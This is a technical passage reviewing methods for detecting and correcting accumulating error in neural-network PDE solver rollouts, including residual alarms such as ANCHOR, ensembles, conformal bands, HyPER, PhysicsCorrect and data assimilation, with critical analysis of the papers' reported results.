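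The formula also replaces a time derivative with a difference between two frames, so even the true solution has a nonzero residual. For a sine wave that travels 0.01 radians per step, this residual is 0.5% of the derivative. At 1 radian per step it is 49%, which would hide most network errors. Solvers that take long steps therefore need a more accurate time formula in the residual.

### ANCHOR, step by step

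Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, use the residual to decide when a classical solver should take over from the network. Their method repeats these steps:

1. The network advances the state by one time step.
2. The program computes the residual and divides its size by the size of the state, giving $\hat r_n = \|r_n\|/\|\hat u_n\|$. Without this division, the residual of a decaying solution would shrink along with the solution.
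3. It updates a moving average, $\eta_n = a\,\hat r_n + (1-a)\,\eta_{n-1}$.
4. It compares $\eta_n$ with a threshold that falls over time, $U e^{-U} e^{-\gamma t}$, where $U$ is the largest absolute value in the initial state.
5. If $\eta_n$ is above the threshold, a classical solver continues from the current predicted state for a fixed number of steps, such as ten. The network then takes over again.

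The weight $a$ determines how many past steps count, roughly the last 10 at $a = 0.1$ and the last 1,000 at $a = 0.001$. With $\gamma = 2$, the threshold falls to 14% of its initial value by time 1. In a test on Burgers' equation, a fixed threshold triggered the solver too late and allowed larger errors.

The factor $Ue^{-U}$ makes the threshold depend on the units. A field with a maximum of 1 has an initial threshold of 0.37. In units ten times smaller, the same field has a maximum of 10 and an initial threshold of 0.00045. The formula therefore needs tuning for each problem.

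Roy and colleagues tested ANCHOR on six equations. The networks predict a rate of change, and a classical formula uses it to advance the state. They trained on the first third or half of each simulation and ran rollouts to the end. These are the times in seconds for one test case of each equation:

| Equation | Classical solver | Network | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 1D | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
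| Burgers, 2D | 7.9 | 0.14 | 4.8 |
| Allen–Cahn, 2D | 3.2 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| Cahn–Hilliard, 2D | 12.4 | 0.38 | 8.9 |
| Navier–Stokes, 2D | 1,488 | 0.90 | 817 |
| Heat, 3D | 2.7 | 0.18 | 1.1 |

On the Navier–Stokes problem, ANCHOR took 55% of the solver's time and about 900 times as long as the network alone. On the one-dimensional Burgers problem, it was slower than the solver alone. If the solver handles a tenth of the steps, the combination can run at most ten times faster than the solver alone, however fast the network is.

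In return, the largest error in the rollout was lower than with the network alone, by about 80% on the two-dimensional Burgers equation, 75% on Cahn–Hilliard, 55% on the heat equation and 33% on Allen–Cahn. A threshold that falls faster triggers more solver calls. On Allen–Cahn, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 10 increased the calls from one to eight and the error reduction from 13% to 56%. Two entries in that comparison are hard to interpret because they list error reductions of 5% and 20% with no solver calls.

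### What the correlations are worth

In one case of the one-dimensional Burgers equation, the moving average correlated at 0.997 with the true error over the rollout, compared with 0.910 for the normalised residual and 0.744 for the raw residual. In the example rollouts that Roy and colleagues show for the six equations, the moving average had correlations between 0.985 and 0.994.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The moving average starts near zero, and with $a = 0.001$ it is practically a running total of the residuals over the whole rollout of 100 to 200 steps. A running total of positive numbers always rises, and rollout error usually rises too, so the two would correlate strongly even if the residual held little information about the error. If the error grew in proportion to the number of steps, the step number would have a correlation of 1 with it. Comparing the moving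 average's correlation with the step number's would show how much the residual adds.

Correlation also does not depend on scale, so a user cannot tell from it which value of $\eta$ corresponds to an error of 5%, or whether the same value means the same error in another rollout. Although the alarm runs without the true solution, choosing $a$ and $\gamma$ well requires some rollouts with known errors.

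### A guarantee that depends on damping

The classical solver starts from the network's wrong state and adds almost no error of its own. The physics determines what happens to the existing error, which shrinks in a dissipative system.

Roy and colleagues prove their guarantee only for the one-dimensional heat equation on a ring of length $L$. They split the error into its average around the ring and a varying part of size $e'$, for which

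$$e'_{n+1} \le (1-\lambda\,\Delta t)\,e'_n + \Delta t\,\|r'_n\|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{4\pi^2 c}{L^2},$$

where $r'_n$ is the varying part of the residual. While the solver runs, the last term is zero and the varying part shrinks. With $L = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.01$, ten solver steps remove more than 99% of it at $c = 1$. At $c = 0.01$ they remove only 4% of an error in the longest wave, although shorter waves fade faster.

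The average part of the error does not shrink, because heat conduction preserves the average temperature. If the network adds a small bias to the average at every step, the bias builds up. Solver calls don't remove it, but resetting the average after each step would.

Roy and colleagues use the inequality to derive a limit on $e'$ when the moving average reaches a threshold $\tau$. They give the limit as $\tau/\lambda$ in the main text and as $\tau/(a\lambda)$ in the appendix. The limit $\tau/\lambda$ assumes that the moving average has settled at the level of the residual, which takes several times $1/a$ steps. Their rollouts are far too short for that at $a = 0.001$, so only $\tau/(a\lambda)$ applies. With $\tau = 0.12$ and $\lambda = 39.5$, the limit is therefore 3.0 instead of 0.003.

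A misplaced wave stays misplaced under advection, and errors in a chaotic system keep growing. Roy and colleagues limit their claims to dissipative systems and leave other systems to future work.

When they combined the solver with networks that predict the next state directly, solver calls lowered the error but did not stop it from growing. They attribute this to the networks' lack of a time-integration formula. But the proof does not explain the difference, because any next-state network $f_\theta$ is also an Euler step with the rate $(f_\theta(u)-u)/\Delta t$, and the same inequality applies to it. A simpler explanation is that these networks make larger one-step errors, which build up again quickly between solver calls.

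### Small residual, large error

A sine wave that is 0.3 radians late satisfies the advection equation exactly, so its residual is zero, but its relative error is $2\sin 0.15$, or about 30%.

Suppose a network's predicted wave falls another 0.01 radians behind in each of the first 30 steps, and the network then makes no further errors. The residual drops to zero at step 31, and a moving average with $a = 0.1$ loses 96% of its value within another 30 steps, but the wave stays 0.3 radians late for the rest of the rollout. A running total of the residuals would at least keep a record of the earlier errors.

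The residual can also be large when the error is small. The 0.1% ripple in an earlier example changes the second derivative by 3.6 times its true size, so it would dominate the residual of the heat equation, even though the true dynamics would remove the ripple almost at once.

*NeuroForge* (Jabbary and Ghanavati, 2026) tested the link between residual and error on steady airflow around wing sections, where there are no time steps and so no accumulation. The rank correlation between a prediction's residual and its error was 0.61 for the strongest network and about 0.40 and 0.85 for two others. The residual identified the worst tenth of the predictions well.

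Making the residual smaller did not make the predictions better, however. In one experiment, more rounds of a learned correction lowered the error in one velocity component from 3.92 to 2.29 while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.62. Jabbary and Ghanavati explain that the reference flows have a sizeable residual on the grid they used. A field can therefore satisfy the equations on that coarse grid better than the reference does and still be further from the right answer.

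### Turning a residual into an error estimate

To get from residual to error, one needs to know what the equation does to an error after it enters. Suppose each unit of time adds an error of size 0.001 for 50 time units:

| System | What happens to old error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Heat equation on a ring, $c = 0.01$, $L = 1$, for errors that average to zero around the ring | shrinks at a rate of at least 0.39 | at most 0.0025 |
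| Advection | persists | at most 0.05 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, length 100 | grows at an average rate of 0.088 | about 0.9 |

The ratio of total error to residual is called a stability constant. Here it is about 2.5, 50 and 900. The 2.5 leaves out any error in the ring's average temperature, which persists and can build up to 0.05, as under advection. The 900 is a rough estimate, not a guaranteed limit, because it uses the average growth rate. For many nonlinear equations, nobody knows a useful constant.

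A single constant is also crude, because some errors matter more than others. Suppose the user only needs one number from the final state, such as the pollution at a sensor. Let $w_N$ be the weights that compute this number from the state at step $N$. For small errors and an exact starting state, the error in that number is approximately

$$\Delta t \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \langle w_{n+1}, r_n\rangle, \qquad w_n = K_n^{\top} w_{n+1},$$

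where $K_n$ is the Jacobian of the true flow map. The second formula runs the linearised equation backward from the sensor. This is adjoint weighting, which Jabbary and Ghanavati trace to work by Becker and Rannacher in 2001. If a river flows at speed 1 and the sensor is at position 10, the reading at time 5 depends on the residual near position 7 at time 2. A large residual anywhere else at that time has no effect on the reading.

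The backward run takes about as much compute as another simulation, so it is better suited to checking a rollout after it finishes than to checking for error at every step. In a chaotic system, the weights grow exponentially as the run goes further back in time.

One can also estimate the whole error field by solving a linearised version of the equation for the correction that would bring the residual to zero, as Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design*. For example, if the equation is $u^2 - 2 = 0$ and the guess is 1.5, the residual is 0.25 and the derivative is 3, so the estimated correction is $-0.25/3 = -0.083$. The true correction is $-0.086$.

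Singh and colleagues prove that the average error of this estimate is at most a constant factor times the average squared error of the original prediction. The factor is half the product of a stability constant and a measure of how fast the linearised equation changes with the state. If the factor is 1 and the original error is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.01. If the factor is 20, the limit is 0.2, so the estimate may be off by more than the original error. The paper is not about rollouts. In a rollout, the linearised equation has to cover all the steps so far, because solving it for the latest step alone would leave out the error from earlier steps.

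Some equations allow a strict upper bound on the error of any approximate solution. Fanaskov, Rudikov and Oseledets (2024), in *Neural functional a posteriori error estimates*, compute such bounds using an extra field, which a network can predict along with the solution. If this field is poor, the bound is looser but still holds. Their examples include a time-dependent equation for a substance that drifts and spreads, but their networks represent the whole solution at once instead of stepping through time. The bound also has to be derived separately for each type of equation. In a chaotic system, any such bound must grow exponentially, since the error itself can grow that fast.

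### Disagreement between models or samples

An alarm can also use the spread between several predictions, which requires no equation. In an ensemble, the user trains several networks from different random initial weights and runs them side by side. Each network accumulates its own errors, so the spread can grow as the rollout gets worse.

The spread of an ensemble does not show any error that all its members share. If every network makes a wave 0.3 too high and the networks differ from one another by only 0.02, the ensemble looks reliable. Networks trained on data from the same crude solver may well share such a bias. An ensemble of weather models that magnify small errors too slowly would also have too little spread.

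The residual and the ensemble spread can complement each other. Jabbary and Ghanavati used the two scores, separately and together, to reject the worst-scoring tenth of their predictions. The residual alone achieved about 67% of the error reduction possible with perfect knowledge of the errors, and both scores together achieved about 91%.

*DiffusionRollout* uses the spread between random samples from a single diffusion model. In its test on the Gray–Scott equation, a model of two reacting chemicals, the network takes four frames as input and predicts the next six. The method draws two samples of these six frames and computes their standard deviation at each grid point. It then advances to the last frame whose overall spread is below a tolerance, or by one frame if none qualifies. The accepted frames become part of the next input.

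A fixed number of frames per call has to compromise between feeding back less reliable frames and making more network calls. These are the relative errors over rollouts of about 95 frames:

| Problem | Six frames per call | Best fixed number | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray–Scott | 0.462 | 0.406 (two frames) | 0.391 |
| Turbulent mixing of gases | 0.323 | 0.321 (two) | 0.307 |
| Cahn–Hilliard | 0.289 | 0.267 (three) | 0.254 |
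| Uneven diffusion | 0.029 | 0.027 (five) | 0.026 |

The adaptive rule was 4 to 5% better than the best fixed number of frames, which a user would not know in advance. But its tolerance ranged from 0.32 to 5 across problems, so the user has to tune that instead. On Gray–Scott, the method advanced only 1.12 frames per call on average and took 508 seconds, compared with 289 for the fixed two-frame rule.

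A simpler rule stops where the predicted field changes quickly from one frame to the next. It did almost as well, with errors of 0.395, 0.320 and 0.256 on the first three problems, so much of the benefit may come from taking shorter steps when the system changes fast.

Both samples start from the same accepted frames, so if those frames are wrong, the samples can be similar and still be wrong. Like the residual, the spread between them measures the uncertainty of the latest call, not the error built up so far. An ensemble does not have this problem if its members run separately from the start.

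### What 90% coverage means in a rollout

Conformal prediction turns a spread into an error band with a stated probability of containing the true value. The user takes 99 calibration cases, which have known solutions and were not used in training, and divides each prediction's error by its spread. For a 90% band, $q$ is the 90th smallest of these ratios. The band around a new prediction extends $q$ times that prediction's spread in each direction. It contains the true value with at least 90% probability if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. In Jabbary and Ghanavati's steady flows, the bands contained the true value 90.2% of the time.

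The error at step 50 of a rollout depends on the errors at the 49 steps before it, so pooling the frames from a few long rollouts gives far less information than the same number of independent frames would. Each rollout therefore counts as one case.

Calibrating each step separately, across many rollouts, gives a valid 90% band for each step, but the share of rollouts that stay inside the bands throughout can be as high as 90% or as low as zero. Suppose that 90 out of 100 rollouts stay inside for all 100 steps and the other ten are always outside. Coverage is then 90% both at each step and for whole rollouts. If instead every rollout is outside at ten steps, spread so that ten rollouts are outside at each step, coverage at each step is still 90%, but no rollout stays inside from start to finish.

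To cover whole rollouts, the user can set $q$ from the largest ratio in each calibration rollout, as with the threshold of a similarity check. This widens the band, but the band then contains the entire path for at least 90% of new rollouts.

The 90% is also an average over all cases, so coverage could be 98% for the easier four-fifths of flows and 58% for the hardest fifth. If an alarm triggers a solver call, that call changes all later errors, so the calibration rollouts have to include the same alarm and response. The guarantee no longer applies if the new rollout involves a kind of flow that was not in the calibration cases.

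According to Jabbary and Ghanavati, a variant by Gopakumar and colleagues (2025) needs no true solutions because it calibrates the residual itself. Its guarantee covers only the size of the residual, which can be zero even when the solution is wrong, as with the late sine wave.

### What each response does to the error

Once an alarm goes off, the available responses differ mainly in what they do to the error already in the state:

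| Response | Error already present | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Call a classical solver | follows the true physics | the equation and a solver |
| Correct each prediction towards the equation | follows the true physics | the equation and an accurate residual |
| Change the step length | stays in the rollout | a network that allows it |
| Return to an earlier saved state and run a solver from there | loses its most recent part | saved states and a solver |
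| Restart from observations | largely disappears where there are measurements | measurements of the real system |
| Stop | stays as it is | nothing |

For waves and chaotic flows, returning to a saved state has an advantage over ANCHOR's handover because it can discard the error that enters before a moving-average alarm reacts. The physics will not remove that error.

### Learning when to call the solver

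ANCHOR uses a fixed rule. *Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout* (Srikishan, O'Malley and colleagues, 2025) introduces HyPER, in which a second network instead learns to choose between the neural solver and a simulator at each step. It learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its choices to increase a reward. The reward falls as the error grows and as the share of simulator steps moves away from a target such as 30%. Training requires true solutions but no derivatives of the simulator, so HyPER also works with old simulation codes.

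On a rising plume simulated for 20 steps, the squared error summed over the rollout was 0.312 for a U-Net alone and 0.164 with HyPER, which learns when to call a simulator. Calling the simulator equally often at random times gave 0.186, so most of the gain came from using the simulator, not from learning when to call it. The learned choice beat the random one in only 57% of test cases.

The learned choice did much better than random calls when something changed abruptly. In one test, Srikishan and colleagues let fluid escape through the top of the box during steps 12 to 16, a change that was not in the neural solver's training data. HyPER's error was 0.527, compared with 0.865 for random calls, and it had the lower error in 80.5% of cases. But the change happened at the same steps when the decision network was trained and tested, and the network receives the time as an input, so it may have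 learned when the change happens rather than how to recognise a failing prediction. Varying the time of the change would settle this.

A useful test for any alarm is to compare it with the same number of solver calls made at random times. Roy and colleagues report no such comparison for ANCHOR, with either random or regular call times, so it is unclear how much their alarm contributes beyond the solver calls themselves.

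### Correcting every prediction towards the equation

Huang and Perdikaris (2026), in *PhysicsCorrect*, adjust the network's prediction at every step so that the residual becomes nearly zero. They linearise the residual around the prediction and solve for the correction, much as Singh and colleagues do. To save time, they choose a form of the equation in which the residual is linear in the new state,

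$$\text{residual} = A\,\hat u_{n+1} - b(\hat u_n),$$

with the same matrix $A$ at every step. The program can then compute the (pseudo)inverse of $A$ once, before the rollout starts.

The method reduced errors by up to a factor of 100 over rollouts of up to 1,000 steps. In a fluid problem on a 64 by 64 grid, the correction lowered the one-step error from 0.000033 to 0.0000055. It increased the time for 200 steps by 30%, from 0.69 to 0.90 seconds, although the abstract gives the added time as under 5%.

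The algebra suggests a different reading of these results. If $A$ is invertible, the corrected state is

$$\hat u_{n+1} - A^{-1}\bigl(A\,\hat u_{n+1} - b(\hat u_n)\bigr) = A^{-1}\,b(\hat u_n).$$

The network's prediction has cancelled out, leaving one step of an ordinary classical scheme, so any other prediction would have led to the same result. This applies to the fluid problem, where the scheme treats friction implicitly and the flow's own motion explicitly. By the timings above, the correction takes only about 0.2 of the 0.9 seconds, so the classical step alone would have been faster than the network. The right comparison for the method is therefore that classical scheme at the same step length.

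The prediction does matter when the residual is nonlinear in the new state, as in Huang and Perdikaris's test on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The network supplies a starting guess, which the correction improves using an approximate $A$. Recomputing $A$ every 3 to 10 steps hardly helped, but using a less accurate formula for the residual made the results noticeably worse.

The reference solution again had a small residual. When Huang and Perdikaris subtracted it, which requires already knowing the solution, the one-step error fell further, to 0.0000006. The small size of the reference residual also helps to explain why reducing the residual worked here but failed for the steady airflows, where the reference residual was much larger.

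Memory limits the method to modest grids. The inverse matrix has 17 million entries for a 64 by 64 grid and 4.3 billion for a 256 by 256 grid.

### Restarting from observations

Only new information about the real system can correct a wave that is late but otherwise perfect. Weather centres provide it by regularly combining their latest forecast with new measurements, a process called data assimilation. For a single quantity, the standard formula is

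$$\text{new value} = \text{prediction} + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(\text{measurement} - \text{prediction}),$$

where $P$ and $R$ are the variances of the prediction error and the measurement error. If the typical errors are 0.3 and 0.1, the measurement gets 90% of the weight and the combined value has a typical error of 0.095.

How often a rollout must be restarted from measurements depends on how fast errors grow. A neural solver needs a restart sooner than a perfect solver would, because it also adds its own errors.

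The formula needs a realistic value for $P$. If the network underestimates its own error, the formula gives the measurements too little weight and the rollout drifts away from them. Sparse measurements correct some places more than others, which can leave jumps in the field that no training state contains, so a similarity check is worth repeating after the restart. For many rollouts no measurements exist, for example when the simulated wing has not been built.

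### When the equation is unknown

Without the equation, a user cannot compute a residual, call a solver or use the physics to correct a prediction. Even knowing the equation may not be enough if the network doesn't predict every variable in it. Srikishan and colleagues' network, for example, predicts only the concentration of particles in the plume, but the equation for the concentration also contains the velocity.

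Some checks need only the network and recorded data. The user can compare ensemble members, apply a similarity check, or estimate how strongly the network stretches errors, using either the update Jacobian or two nearby rollouts. This estimate does not show whether the real system would stretch errors the same way. A user who does not know the full equations of a flow may still know that its mass stays constant, and can check whether the rollout conserves it.

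Held-out recordings then replace the solver. We can use them to estimate the usual size of the errors when an alarm goes off and to calibrate a conformal band, but only for rollouts no longer than the recordings and under similar conditions. Outside these limits, the remaining responses are to take new measurements or stop the rollout.
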